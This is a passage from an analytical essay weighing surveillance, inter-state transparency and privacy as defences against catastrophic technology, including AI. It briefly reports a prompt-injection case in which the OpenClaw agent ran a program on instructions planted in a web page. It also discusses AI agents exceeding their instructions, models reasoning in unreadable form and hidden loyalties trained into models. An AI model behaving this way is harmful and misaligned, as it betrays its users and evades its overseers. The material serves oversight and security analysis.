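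That figure assumes that we don't know even roughly how many attackers it would take to devastate civilisation. Suppose 1,000 people are willing to attack, and the number needed is equally likely to be between one and 10, between 10 and 100, or between 100 and 1,000. Cutting the willing from 1,000 to 500 helps only if the number needed is between 500 and 1,000, which has a chance of about 10%. If a million people are willing and the range runs from one to a million, with each tenfold step again equally likely, halving them helps in only about 5% of cases. The reasoning is sound if we really are that uncertain. If we knew that an attack would take hundreds of people, persuading some of the willing to give up would help much more.

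Ćirković thinks surveillance could also create new attackers. He calls this the Ye Wenjie effect, after a scientist in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who turns against humanity after being persecuted in the Cultural Revolution. More surveillance would lead to more oppression, which would radicalise more people and seem to justify still more surveillance. The mechanism is plausible, but a novel isn't evidence of how strong it is. By Bostrom's arithmetic, doubling the number of willing attackers would add at most about 5 or 10 percentage points to the risk, an increase that a government with an effective panopticon might accept.

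### Whether defence could do the job instead

A society can also survive a dangerous technology by limiting the harm it does. Vaccines, protective equipment and cleaner indoor air might blunt an engineered pandemic without anybody wearing a tag. Nielsen's account of "recipes for ruin" supports this argument. He once thought that whether such recipes exist depended only on the laws of physics and the level of technology, but now thinks it also depends on contingent facts about the world. For example, a germ that would devastate one population may do little to another that is already immune.

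Bostrom welcomes protective technologies and wants them to arrive before the dangers they protect against. In the conversation with Anderson, he calls them golden balls but says he doesn't know what order the balls will come out in. He worries about weapons that are much easier to invent than any defence. Defence also takes longer, because an attacker needs to succeed only once in one place, while a vaccine has to reach people nearly everywhere.

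The disagreement is partly about definitions. If cheap vaccines would stop a pandemic weapon, the weapon isn't a black ball, and Bostrom's argument doesn't call for surveillance to deal with it. Good defences therefore can't refute the claim that a true black ball would require surveillance, but they make the next ball less likely to be black. The case for surveillance is only as strong as that likelihood, so spending on vaccines weakens it.

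### Whether the surveillance state would be the catastrophe

Bostrom himself raises many of the objections to the panopticon. It could protect despots from rebellion and, as Brin also fears, help an intolerant majority suppress everyone else. A world government would bring the dangers of a single authority, including permanent misrule.

Hobson and Corry (2023), in *Existential security*, add the political worry that measures against risks can keep spreading. This can happen, they argue, because a risk is only a condition that makes some later harm possible, whereas a threat has a definite cause. They also fear that a global security elite would define the "humanity" to be protected and choose the means of protecting it. Ćirković says that they misunderstand Bostrom and that his measures would be only as drastic as the threat required. But someone would still have to decide how large the threat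 was, probably whoever ran the system.

Bostrom answers that states could build the panopticon and leave it mostly switched off until they needed it. They could require several independent parties to approve its use, and show each official only the facts that the official needs. He adds that a careful project begun in calm times might prevent a worse one from being built in a panic. He concedes that a system on standby still makes oppression more likely, and that even one that was never abused might lead others to build copies without its safeguards.

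These answers reduce the danger by an unknown amount, and whether the panopticon is worth building depends on that amount. Suppose there is a 10% chance of a black ball and the panopticon would stop half of the resulting disasters. It would then lower the risk of devastation by 5 percentage points. If it also raised the chance of a permanent world tyranny by more than 5 points, and tyranny were as bad as devastation, building it would be a mistake. Bostrom doesn't estimate either number. His definition of devastation also covers only deaths and lost output, so a stable and prosperous tyranny wouldn't count as devastation. But he mentions a stricter version of the hypothesis, about extinction or the permanent blighting of humanity's potential. Under that version, a permanent tyranny could count as the catastrophe.

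### When the dangerous party is an AI agent

A freedom tag monitors a person, so it would miss most of what an AI agent does. Bostrom expects power over physical space to extend to the digital world, because authorities who could see what people typed and what was on their screens wouldn't need to break their encryption. But an agent doesn't type or look at a screen. The tag would show a person giving the agent a task and perhaps reading the result a day later, while everything in between would happen on servers. To see that work, the authorities would need the agent's logs or some check on the chips, and the tag would then add little.

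The apocalyptic residual also works differently for AI agents. Bostrom relies on variation among people, and Nielsen notes that categories such as "diverse motivations" may not fit beings very unlike humans. If each of a million people independently has a one-in-a-million chance of being willing to attack, the chance that at least one is willing is about 63%. If there is a one-in-a-million chance that a model is disposed to attack, the chance that any of its million identical copies is dangerous is still one in a million, but if one copy is dangerous, they all are. Real agents fall somewhere between these two cases because they have different instructions and tools, and nobody knows the true odds for any model.

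This makes it more valuable to examine a model before release than to monitor each copy afterwards. It also makes changing motives, a remedy Bostrom considers nearly hopeless for people, more promising for AI. Developers already shape what their models are inclined to do, but their methods are unreliable, and anyone can undo their work by training an open-weight model further.

Bostrom's argument best fits one of the report's three test cases, the person preparing an attack. An AI model can supply skill that a would-be attacker lacks, so more of the people willing to carry out an attack would be able to do so. A surveillance tag might record what such a person bought or built, as well as their conversation with the model.

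Worldwide surveillance is less suited to catching an undeclared training run. In a footnote, Bostrom gives the race to build superintelligent machines as a possible real case of Type 2a, because a leading developer may have to choose between launching an unsafe system and losing the lead to somebody more reckless. Tags worn by staff might expose a company that was hiding a project from its government, but would do nothing about a government that was hiding its own. Bostrom thinks better domestic surveillance could make arms treaties easier to verify, but finds it equally plausible that it would, overall, make conflict between states more dangerous.

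An agent can exceed its instructions without having an apocalyptic motive. Many owners gain a little by giving their agents more freedom, and each adds a little to the risk, which resembles Bostrom's Type 2b vulnerability. Bostrom doesn't always call for constant surveillance in such cases. Polluters, for example, do their damage slowly, so a state can hold them to account afterwards and tolerate a few who escape. Good logs and liability for owners might work the same way for agents whose mistakes are small, but they would come too late for an agent that could do enormous damage in an afternoon.

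AI would also do most of the watching, since no human staff could view billions of feeds. The people who control the system would therefore depend less on others. Bostrom observes that rulers who kill large numbers of their own people usually face revolt and economic collapse, and that a centralised AI police force and robot workers could remove both risks. He adds that such rulers would have less reason to kill, because they could hold power without killing.

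Nielsen nevertheless suggests that it may be better to perfect surveillance than AI. He argues that proposals for provably safe AI work only if well-meaning people build the AI, whereas surveillance is more naturally a monopoly than computing. He would like to see "provably beneficial surveillance", which would suppress catastrophic risks and leave people at least as free as they are now. By "provably" he means very strong guarantees, only some of them mathematical. He has not yet offered a design, but he is encouraged that most surveillance systems have had little outside oversight and no real competition, which leaves obvious improvements untried.

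## Openness between rival developers and states

AI developers and the states behind them could watch one another, which would be a narrower kind of openness than Bostrom's surveillance of everyone by governments. The most detailed proposal comes from the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit known for its 2025 scenario "AI 2027". In July 2026 it published a second scenario, which its announcement, *AI 2040 Plan A*, presents as a recommendation and not a forecast. In it, the United States and China agree to slow AI development so that superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported at the launch that the plan combines slower research with more openness from AI companies and a wider spread of power among companies and countries.

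### What would be open, and to whom

Plan A divides AI data centres into two kinds. Inference centres run only approved models and would host chatbots and almost all agents. R&D centres run experiments and train new models. Plan A would open only the R&D centres. Several companies would keep their machines on one campus, and American and Chinese auditors, using monitoring devices, would make sure each company logged what it did there.

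The logs would go into three databases:

- An opaque database holds the model weights, the numbers a model computes as it runs, and some of the training data and settings. Nobody can look inside it, not even the company's own researchers.
- An internal database holds nearly everything else, including code, prompts and the models' written reasoning. Only people on the campus can read it directly.
- A public database records whatever enters or leaves the campus, including every question that a researcher or a member of the public sends in.

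Anyone could request an item from the internal database, and it would then appear in the public one. The campus would send out only about one megabyte of data a second, or 86 gigabytes a day, to make model weights harder to steal, and people would bid for a share of that capacity. Algorithms take up little space, so the authors expect nearly all of them to become public immediately. Outsiders could also buy computing time on the campus and experiment on half-trained models, with the same access as the company's staff.

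All this is meant to support a deal between two governments that don't trust each other. Each would see how the other was using its chips. If one disliked a training method, the two would discuss and perhaps ban it. A threat called mutually assured compute destruction would back these discussions. Either country could wreck the other's AI data centres, but would lose its own in return.

### Why the authors prefer it to secrecy

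The AI Futures Project compared four arrangements. The percentages are its own very rough guesses at how much progress in algorithms would leak.

| Arrangement | Who sees the research | New frontier models? | Share leaked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total research transparency | Almost everyone, almost at once | Yes | 67% |
| Filtered transparency | Researchers and auditors on a guarded site; others get redacted reports | Yes | 47% |
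| Algorithmic security | Only people who stay confined to the site | Yes | 14% |
| Shutdown | Nobody, since large-scale research stops | No | None to leak |

Even total transparency doesn't leak everything, because some progress comes from better training data, which stays partly hidden. The last row resembles the agreement proposed by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. That agreement would restrict large training runs and dangerous research, so rivals would have much less to inspect.

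The choice among the first three arrangements depends on whether secret projects or bad regulation is the greater danger. Leaked algorithms help secret projects, but keeping algorithms secret makes regulators dependent on the companies that own them. The authors worry more about bad regulation. They also doubt that anyone could keep algorithms from a determined state for long, so they would rather discourage the invention of new ones and let most progress come from larger training runs.

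One argument for openness between rival developers is that it would weaken their incentive to build models whose reasoning people can't read. Today's leading models mostly reason in readable words, which helps researchers notice when a model is planning something bad. A model that reasoned in unreadable numbers might be more capable, so each company has a motive to develop one, if only because a competitor might do so first. If every company could see every other company's research, none would gain a lasting advantage from such a model, and each could check that its rivals weren't working on one.

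A commenter on the announcement replied that this neglects the advantage of moving first. That objection is stronger the longer copying takes. If a rival can adopt a new method in a week, the inventor gains little by being first. If the rival must train a new model to use it, the inventor could stay ahead for months.

The authors also want to stop companies or governments from training hidden loyalties into models that armies and ministries will rely on. Public training records would let outsiders look for evidence of this. Government auditors might miss such a loyalty or share the politics behind it. This seems a strong reason to open the records to the public as well as to the two governments, provided that somebody outside is able and willing to read them.

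### What the critics say

*Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, by Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes Boaz Barak of OpenAI, who disagrees with parts of the plan but loves its push to share information and distribute access widely. Mowshowitz doesn't endorse the plan as written, though he wants people to work on it seriously. Many critics reject its premise. According to discussion under *Our response to Seb Krier on Plan A*, most of the dispute stems from disagreement over whether AIs will ever become much smarter than people. People who think they won't have little reason to accept the plan's burdens.

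The hardest objection from people who accept the premise is about bargaining. Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* points out that the deal would give China access to algorithms and time to catch up, the concessions Washington is least likely to make. If the deal instead preserved a decisive American lead, Beijing would see it as containment. Plan A acknowledges that the leading companies and much of the US executive branch would probably oppose it.

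The essay *AI 2040 is it actually a deal* considers what happens after the two sides have seen each other's research and disagree about it. In the scenario, a majority of nations, weighted by "bargaining clout", decides which practices are unsafe. The essay objects that this leaves the powerful to threaten one another as before, whereas treaties normally narrow the ways a dispute can be settled. Nuclear deterrence also had a fairly clear alarm, since radar can detect a missile launch. With AI, the alarm would be a panel of experts who often disagree, so each government might fear that the other would destroy its data centres for some unrelated reason.

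A co-author of the plan replied that openness and deterrence would still be better than the present situation, even if countries had to improvise when disputes arose, and invited better proposals. That is a reasonable defence of the plan as an outline, but a government would want the missing part before deciding whether to make its economy vulnerable to a rival.

The same essay argues that China probably would not feel it needed a deal. It estimates that American models are about eight months ahead and notes that China leads in batteries, industrial robots and electricity generation. The plan's author answered that whichever side is behind has more reason to want a deal, so the United States would want one more if China grew stronger. This is true, but if the two countries were level and each expected to win, possibly neither would want one.

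Openness of this kind is also hard to reverse, because a government that stops publishing new algorithms can't take back the ones it has already published. The commenter who pointed to the advantage of moving first also worried that newly published techniques could make existing open-weight models dangerous. Someone preparing an attack might then benefit from the openness while barely appearing in the research logs.

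The effect of openness on an undeclared training run depends on where the run takes place. A company that disguised a forbidden run as a permitted one on an open campus would have to fool everyone who might analyse the logs, which is much harder than fooling a few overworked auditors. A secret site elsewhere would have no public logs, and its staff could use most of the world's published algorithms. When an agent exceeds its instructions, outsiders could study how its developer trained it and perhaps reproduce the fault. They would usually do so after the event, because most agents run in the inference centres, whose records the plan doesn't open to the public.

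### Enough inspection, but not too much

Arms control has long faced the difficulty that Friedman describes. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that countries keep paying for arms races, even when an agreed limit would leave both sides richer, because of what inspectors would learn beyond whether a country is complying. Fear of cheating, the usual explanation, is not enough, because a country can remove that fear by letting inspectors look wherever they like.

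In their model, a deal must let inspectors see enough that a country wouldn't gain by cheating, but not so much that the inspecting country would do better by breaking the deal and using what it had learned, for example to choose targets for an attack. If inspection revealed only whether a country was cheating, some deal would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat.

Invented numbers show how the two requirements can conflict. Suppose that inspectors who see a share *x* of a country's facilities have a probability *x* of catching it if it cheats. Successful cheating would gain the country 30 points compared with keeping the deal, and being caught would cost it 20. It stays honest if

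20*x* ≥ 30(1 − *x*), which means *x* ≥ 0.6.

The inspecting country could use everything it saw to gain an advantage worth 50*x* points, but would then lose the deal, which is worth 20 points to it. It keeps its word if

50*x* ≤ 20, which means *x* ≤ 0.4.

Inspectors would have to see at least 60% of the facilities but no more than 40%, so no level of inspection works, and both countries lose a deal that would have benefited them. If the secrets were less useful, so that seeing everything was worth only 25 points, the upper limit would rise to 80%, and any level between 60% and 80% would work.

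Coe and Vaynman find this problem in three very different settings: Iraq after the Gulf War, the period between the world wars, and the Cold War. Iraq obstructed inspectors even though it had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996, because it feared the United States would use the inspections to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that might have exposed its military weaknesses, while France insisted on them because of Germany. The great powers managed to limit only large warships, which spies could count.

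Together these arms races account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries. The problem therefore arose in very expensive contests, but it did not necessarily decide each of them. Vaynman has since argued in a book that domestic uncertainty, such as after a change of leader, can also make an agreement possible.

The trade-off in inspection is milder for things that are large, few and slow to build, and large AI data centres fit that description fairly well. It is worse for things that look like ordinary civilian goods or sit next to other secrets. Permitted and forbidden training runs use the same chips, and the code an inspector would read to tell them apart may be the company's most valuable secret. Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, add that states don't want to give up a technology's civilian benefits to limit its military use.

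Total research transparency sets *x* close to 1 for research. In the first example, this would deter cheating but break the deal, since the inspecting country could gain 50 points by exploiting what it saw. Plan A tries to avoid this by letting each country use its rival's algorithms, so that doing so doesn't violate the deal. But the leading country then loses its lead on the first day instead of risking it later. The trade-off therefore becomes a question of how much each country gives up, and the United States would give up the most.

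### How nuclear treaties rationed what inspectors saw

The earliest Soviet-American arms limits avoided the problem by keeping inspectors out. The SALT I agreements of 1972 covered missile launchers and similar objects that satellites could count. Coe and Vaynman think better spying from outside made this deal possible. The INF Treaty of 1987, which banned a whole class of missiles, allowed inspectors in. By then both sides thought inspections would reveal less of military value than they had feared in an earlier round of talks.

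New START, the 2010 treaty between the United States and Russia, combined several limited kinds of openness. Twice a year, each side gave the other figures on its missiles, bombers and launchers and where they were based, and it notified the other when it moved them. Each could make up to 18 short-notice inspections a year. Inspectors could choose a missile and count its warheads, but the hosts could keep the warheads covered to hide what they looked like.

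Even this limited openness depended on each state's continued consent. Russia suspended its part in the treaty's transparency process in February 2023, a year after invading Ukraine, according to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control*. The treaty expired in February 2026. An analysis in War on the Rocks nevertheless finds that countries have reached arms control agreements in tense periods as well as calm ones.

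Under a treaty that required countries to dismantle warheads, inspectors would want to know that an object was a real warhead and not a dummy, and its owner would want to hide the design. In 2014 the physicists Alexander Glaser and Robert Goldston and the computer scientist Boaz Barak proposed a way to satisfy both. A beam of neutrons passes through the object into a bank of detectors, each of which counts the neutrons that reach it. The owner secretly loads each detector beforehand with a starting count, chosen so that a real warhead will bring every total to the same number.

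For example, if a genuine warhead lets 300 neutrons through to one detector and 450 to another, and the target is 1,000, the owner preloads them with counts of 700 and 550. The inspector sees 1,000 on both, apart from random variation, and learns nothing about the warhead's shape. A dummy would produce uneven totals. To stop the owner from loading the detectors to suit a dummy, the inspector randomly chooses which loaded bank of detectors to use on the object being inspected and which to use on a warhead already accepted as genuine.

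Researchers have tested the idea on simple objects, but no treaty uses it. The test shows whether an object matches one the inspector already trusts. Inspecting a training run is harder because the inspector needs to know whether a new program is dangerous, and there may be no trusted example to compare it with.

### When knowing a rival's progress makes a race worse

Openness could do harm even if nobody cheated or stole anything. In *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled teams racing to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a level of capability and chooses a level of care from 0 to 1. Care slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus care wins. The chance of avoiding disaster equals the winner's level of care.

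The result depends on the teams' "enmity", or how bad they consider a rival's victory. An enmity of 0.4 means that a team considers it 40% as bad as a disaster, according to *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), which builds on the model.

Suppose two teams have an enmity of 1, and each has a capability equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. If neither team knows its own capability or its rival's, both choose a care level of 0.5, and half of all races end in disaster. If both teams know both capabilities, the leader's care level equals its lead. A team that is 0.1 ahead chooses a care level of 0.1, because if it took any more care, its rival could abandon caution and win. The average lead is one third, so about 67% of races end in disaster. Knowledge makes a race safer when the lead is greater than 0.5, but smaller leads are more common.

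In the model, the leader's care equals its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. Total research transparency would shrink the lead towards zero, but sharing research should also reduce enmity by making losing less painful. If enmity fell from 1 to 0.2, a lead of 0.1 would allow a care level of 0.5 instead of 0.1. Openness about progress could therefore be dangerous unless the gains were shared too.

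The model's main limitation is that each team chooses once and cannot react. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024) also study safety in races between unequal rivals with incomplete information. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) let two firms respond to each other over time. Each firm advances until it stops for good, and the firm in front creates the risk of a disaster that would ruin both. When one firm stops, the other learns of it only after a random delay. Each firm also suspects that its rival may be the kind that never stops.

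The firms can end the race in two ways, and faster news affects each way differently. One firm can stop first and hope that the other notices and follows. Faster news makes this more attractive, because the firm that stops first spends less time falling behind. Alternatively, both can stop on an agreed date. Faster news can undermine this, because a firm loses less by continuing past the date until it has confirmation that its rival has stopped.

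In one of Fudenberg and Koh's worked examples, each firm puts the chance that its rival is willing to stop at about 8%. If their unit of time is a year, an agreed stop can hold when news about the rival takes more than about 2.3 years on average to arrive. When it takes between about seven months and 2.3 years, the firms always race until disaster. When it takes less than about seven months, stopping first becomes worthwhile. Such low trust is enough only because racing in the example carries a 63% chance of disaster in the first year. The exact times mean little, but the pattern suggests that a modest improvement in monitoring could make matters worse, even if a larger one would make them better.

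Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, discussed this result in issue 468 of his newsletter, *Import AI*. He concludes that slowing AI would require both information from companies and tools to check it, much as nuclear arms control did. The result supports his conclusion if the tools are fast, but gives less support to a scheme in which companies publish an audited report every year or two.

In September 2026, *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) examined firms that can slow down and speed up again. The heads of several American AI companies had just called for slower development. In this model, firms can sometimes keep each other to a safe pace without a government, because each knows that breaking away would set off a race. But if a firm can hide its best models for a while before releasing them, it can build a lead before its rival responds.

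Putting a moderate, constant risk into their formula, with growth and discount rates from one of their examples, shows the size of the effect. Keeping to the safe pace is worth 0.40 to each firm per unit of its current profit. Breaking away is worth 0.36 if the rival notices at once and 0.44 if it never notices, so the agreement survives only if the rival notices quickly. Firms can hold back despite long delays in noticing if the risk is high enough, but at a low enough risk they race even if they can see everything.

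These results are compatible with the older one. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's teams learn who is ahead and can respond only by taking more risk, whereas Fudenberg and Koh's firms learn whether a rival is holding back and can match what it does. A security plan would benefit most from quick news about conduct, such as whether a company has started a training run it promised to postpone. It may have less need to publish regular updates on who is ahead.

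### Evaluators inside the companies

AI companies have so far opened their work only to a few selected outsiders. A staff member at the evaluation group METR described the limits of this access on the blog Planned Obsolescence. For a report on the risk of losing control of AI, METR sent questions to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. Each question needed an obvious connection to that risk, so METR couldn't just ask a company to describe its training process. Lawyers and press officers reviewed the answers. For months, while the companies decided what to redact, only a small group within METR could see and discuss all the material.

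The METR writer would prefer total research transparency, which would let outsiders look for problems they hadn't thought of in advance. A friend compared assessing a company without it to checking a building's security without the blueprints, by asking the owner about any doors that might be unlocked. But the writer thinks total transparency would be very hard to achieve, because it would wipe out much of the companies' most valuable property and a large part of the American lead. The writer expects the world to settle for something based on outside auditors.

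The writer is especially hopeful about embedded assessments, in which an evaluator works inside a company instead of sending it questions. METR has begun trying them.

An embedded assessment is similar to the filtered transparency in Plan A's table, except that the company chooses the auditors and no foreign government is among them. It suits the companies because it exposes few of their secrets to competitors. An embedded evaluator can also follow up an odd answer, which isn't possible with a questionnaire. Everyone else has to trust the evaluator's judgement, often without seeing the evidence. The arrangement still excludes researchers at rival companies, whom the METR writer considers the critics with the most relevant expertise and the best incentives.

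Secrecy also restricts the evaluators. METR's first exercise of this kind involved a single employee, who spent three weeks hiding any hint of how it was going, even in meetings with a manager. And an arrangement that reassures American readers may not reassure officials in Beijing, who have no particular reason to trust an American nonprofit.

Embedded evaluators could still make restraint between companies easier. If they could tell competitors within days that a company had broken a promise to slow down, they would shorten the delay in detecting a breach, which matters in Fudenberg and Koh's models, without revealing any algorithms. Taking months to agree on redactions would hinder this more than the redactions themselves.

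## Privacy as a means of security

Supporters of the privacy strategy want most safety checks to be narrow, like an evaluator's report that reveals a broken promise but no algorithms. They expect rivals to accept such checks more readily, and they also think privacy itself makes people safer.

People more often defend privacy as a matter of freedom or dignity. The Ethereum Foundation (2025), which supports the Ethereum blockchain, defines it as the freedom to choose what you share, when, and with whom. *Privacy, Power, and the Self* (2026) draws on the sociologist Erving Goffman, who compared social life to a performance. People need a back stage, such as the kitchen before a dinner party, where nobody is judging them. Someone who fears an engineered pandemic could agree and still think that dignity must give way to survival. That person would find it harder to dismiss the security argument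 that exposing everyone's data makes attacks easier.

### Why Buterin changed his mind

Vitalik Buterin makes the security argument in his April 2025 essay "Why I support privacy", but he once held nearly the opposite view. In a comment that moera-blog's *Vitalik Buterin on privacy* reposts, he recalls thinking that in a well-run society everyone should probably see everything. He thought privacy tools would help ordinary people get round silly regulations and stop the government from being the only one able to see. CryptoSlate's *Ethereum Founder Vitalik Buterin Shifts Stance on Privacy* covered the comment in 2018, during the scandal over Cambridge Analytica's use of Facebook data.

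Three of his reasons for changing his mind would apply even in a perfectly equal society, so they count against Brin's second city even if everyone there really can see everything. The economist Robin Hanson and others persuaded him that people do many things just to impress one another, and he came to see privacy as giving them room to do what makes them happy instead. He also realised how miserable a law-abiding citizen can make someone else's life. Finally, he watched internet mobs get people fired for their political views, and stopped trusting social pressure to produce good results.

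*Web3 Devs Must Prioritise Privacy As Govt Can't Be Trusted* (McDonald, 2025) reports that the 2025 essay also says the transparent society rested on two optimistic assumptions. The first was that world leaders would be generally well-intentioned and sane. The second was that culture would keep growing more tolerant, so nobody would need to fear harsh judgement from their peers. Buterin says that there is no major country where people broadly agree that the first is true, and that tolerance has been falling. The Chinese-language news site BlockTempo reports that he also mentions a stranger in Chiang Mai who secretly photographed him and put the picture online. Few people are as famous as Buterin, but he thinks anyone may one day be unusual in a way that attracts attention.

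He offers no measurements for either claim, and tolerance has surely risen in some places and fallen in others. But it is hard to deny that nobody can count on good rulers and tolerant neighbours for as long as the data lasts, and his argument requires only this weaker claim.

### Testing the security argument

Buterin's case for privacy as protection comes down to four premises:

1. Information about people gives power over them.
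2. AI makes it much easier to combine and exploit scattered data.
3. People and systems are easier to manipulate or attack when their details are exposed.
4. Stores of monitoring data attract thieves.

He concludes that the safest way to handle data on a large scale is to collect as little of it as possible in one place.

The first premise is true, but it also explains why the police want information. If the police know that someone has bought the ingredients of a weapon, they have power over that person, and most people would want them to have that power. The premise supports privacy mainly where the watcher has poor reasons for watching and power is as unequal as in Schneier's example of the police check. *Privacy's Trust Gap* describes a similar inequality between most people and the institutions that control their data.

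Simple arithmetic supports the second premise. Suppose someone wants to find one person from a city of 8 million in a database without names. Knowing the person's birthday, without the year, leaves about 22,000 candidates. Knowing their sex leaves 11,000. Knowing that they live in a neighbourhood with one in 200 of the city's residents leaves 55, and knowing that they have an occupation shared by one person in 50 leaves about one. None of these facts is secret, and a patient investigator could always have combined them, but AI makes it easy to do the same for all 8 million people.

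AI can also draw surprising conclusions from a single source. *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* (Trask, Bluemke and colleagues, 2020) cites research showing that detailed readings from a home's electricity meter can reveal when people are in and even which television channel they are watching. People who agreed to a smart meter probably didn't expect it to reveal this information.

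The third premise needs more qualification. In *Privacy Requires Security, Not Abstinence*, the technology writer Simson Garfinkel (2009) says he would be a fool to print his Social Security number, because criminals would use it to impersonate him. But printing it is dangerous only because banks and officials treat knowing the number as proof of identity. If they asked for better proof, he could print it safely. So exposure sometimes does harm because of a separate weakness, and fixing that weakness may work better than hiding the information.

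For systems, the premise applies more to keys and personal data than to designs. In a September 2025 essay translated by ChainCatcher, Buterin argues that software, hardware and even biotechnology should be open source and, ideally, verifiable by users. Otherwise people have to ask whether they trust whoever built the technology.

The hijacking of an AI agent is a security failure, but the damage depends on privacy, because the hijacker can use everything the agent can see. Buterin (2026), in *My self-sovereign / local / private / secure LLM setup, April 2026*, quotes security researchers who asked OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent, to summarise some web pages. One page contained instructions to download and run a program, and the agent followed them. Other researchers found malicious instructions in about 15% of the add-ons they examined.

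Buterin therefore runs his own agent on a laptop. It can read his messages, but needs his approval to send any to other people. He hopes that people and models make different mistakes. If each misses one bad request in ten and their mistakes are unrelated, both will miss only one in a hundred, but the second check adds nothing if the same trick fools both. Users who want the most capable AI still have to send their data to someone else. When Buterin's local model failed at a difficult programming task, he sent the task to Claude, which solved it on the first attempt.

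Buterin's fourth premise concerns the risks of storing monitoring data and of building "back doors", which are built-in ways for a government to read protected data. Officials might misuse or sell the data, hackers might steal it, and a new regime might use it against the people it describes. He adds that, in practice, back doors give access to many companies as well as the government. Nobody can recall copies of the data after a breach, and even a small yearly risk of a breach adds up. If a database has a 2% chance of a breach each year, the chance of at least one breach in 20 years is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33%.

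The premise is a stronger argument for collecting less data than for moving the same data into people's homes, because it doesn't show that people would guard their data better themselves. If a central store holds a million people's records and has a 2% chance each year of losing them all, the expected loss is 20,000 records a year. If each person keeps one record at home with the same 2% risk, the expected loss is also 20,000. A thief will put far more effort into attacking the central store, where one theft can yield a million records, but a specialist may also defend it far better than a person with an old phone could defend their own record.

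### Dangerous people want privacy too

Privacy would also protect someone preparing an attack. *The crypto wars* describes the argument of the FBI and other agencies that unbreakable encryption would let terrorists and spies plan in secret. In IEET's *Can We Save Freedom by Hiding?*, Brin argues that elites will use any method of concealment far better than ordinary people, and that software sold to hide users' tracks may report everything to its makers. Open-source tools would help with dishonest software, because outsiders could inspect them, but would do less about elites, who can hire experts to use the same tools well.

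Buterin responds to police concerns about privacy by arguing that authorities already have more information than ever, even without warrants, according to Cryptopolitan's *Ethereum’s Vitalik Buterin calls for stronger privacy tools to counter centralization* (2025). This answer is weak in the case of a rare attacker who leaves few traces, since extensive data about everyone else won't help find them. His better answer is that a person can prove a single fact and keep everything else private.

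His example is proving that he has a Canadian passport and is over 18. The government has already digitally signed the details in the passport, and anyone can check that signature but nobody else can produce it. His phone then makes a zero-knowledge proof, which is a cryptographic way to prove a statement without revealing anything else. It proves that he holds details with a valid Canadian signature and that the date of birth in them is at least 18 years ago. A website can check the proof without learning his name or birthday.

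A system called Privacy Pools applies the idea to money. Someone spending cryptocurrency proves that it didn't come from any hack or theft on a public list, without showing where it did come from. A thief can't produce this proof if the theft is on the list. But the list leaves out thefts that nobody has discovered yet, and whoever keeps it could add innocent people. Privacy tools are also still unreliable. In *Getting Serious About Ethereum Privacy*, a 2025 talk, Buterin describes tools that stopped working after an update or on a particular internet connection.

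Both examples depend on a record that somebody else has already made, such as a passport office's record of a date of birth. Proving single facts therefore works well for things like age, ownership and permission, but badly for intentions, because no office can vouch that a person isn't planning an attack. An agent could prove who owns it and what it may do, which would help the owners of other systems turn away an agent that exceeds its instructions. Somebody asking a model about pathogens could prove that they work for a university, but not that they mean well.

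Buterin would go further and let people use AI models anonymously, so that the company couldn't tell whether two requests came from the same person. His proposal penalises abusive requests, which could deter spam, but a company that can't link requests can't notice when several harmless-looking questions add up to a plan. In Tumbler Ridge, the company already had trouble recognising that two accounts belonged to the same person.

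Easy proofs could also reduce privacy. If honest people can easily prove something, anyone who declines looks suspicious. Once a few tenants prove that they have no criminal record, landlords may start asking every applicant, who would then have no practical way to keep the fact private. So being able to disclose one fact at a time protects people only if rules also limit who may ask for which facts.

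### Structured transparency in five parts

Trask and colleagues generalize this approach and call it structured transparency. They define it as the degree to which a system enforces predetermined rules about who should know what, when they should know it, and what they may do with it.

Such rules are hard to enforce because people who receive information can usually copy it and use it as they like. It is also hard to share one fact without revealing others. For example, a driver's licence that shows a doorman someone's age also shows their address. Cutting the date of birth out of the licence and showing only that piece wouldn't help, because the doorman would have no reason to trust it. An independent overseer could inspect everything and report only the relevant fact, but someone would then have to monitor the overseer.

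The framework divides a solution into five parts. For example, a landlord may want to know whether a tenant earns at least three times the rent. Normally the tenant would hand over payslips, which also show the employer, tax code and pension. A more careful system would work as follows.

- **Input privacy** means that others can process your information without seeing it. A program compares the tenant's pay with the rent, but neither the landlord nor the company running the program can read the payslips.
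- **Output privacy** means that the recipient can't work backwards from the answer to the hidden information. The landlord sees only "yes" or "no". But this isn't enough if the landlord can ask again with different amounts. If the salary lies between £0 and £64,000, ten well-chosen questions will narrow it to a range of about £63, so the system must limit the number of questions.
- **Input verification** means that the recipient can check where the information came from. The employer signs each payslip digitally, so the tenant can't invent one.
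- **Output verification** means that the recipient can check the processing. The landlord gets proof that the program made the agreed comparison, and didn't just print "yes".
- **Flow governance** concerns who can change the rules. The landlord can't add a question about the tenant's medical bills unless the tenant, or perhaps a tenants' association, also agrees.

Leaving out any one part can ruin the arrangement. Without input verification, for instance, the landlord could get an answer that protects privacy but is based on a forged payslip. But not every case needs all five parts. Trask and colleagues think that a scheme for saving electricity with smart meters could do without the two kinds of verification, because nobody involved has a reason to falsify the data.

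The choice of tools also depends on the purpose. Differential privacy, a tool for output privacy, adds random noise to published results so that one person's data hardly affects them. Including a person's data can make any particular result at most *e*^ε times as likely, where ε is a small number that the designer chooses. This suits a health agency that wants to follow an epidemic without learning who is ill, but not a search for one attacker, because the method hides the individual the searchers want to find. If ε is 0.1 and a system would raise an alarm 1% of the time without the attacker's data, adding that data can increase the rate to at most about 1.1%.

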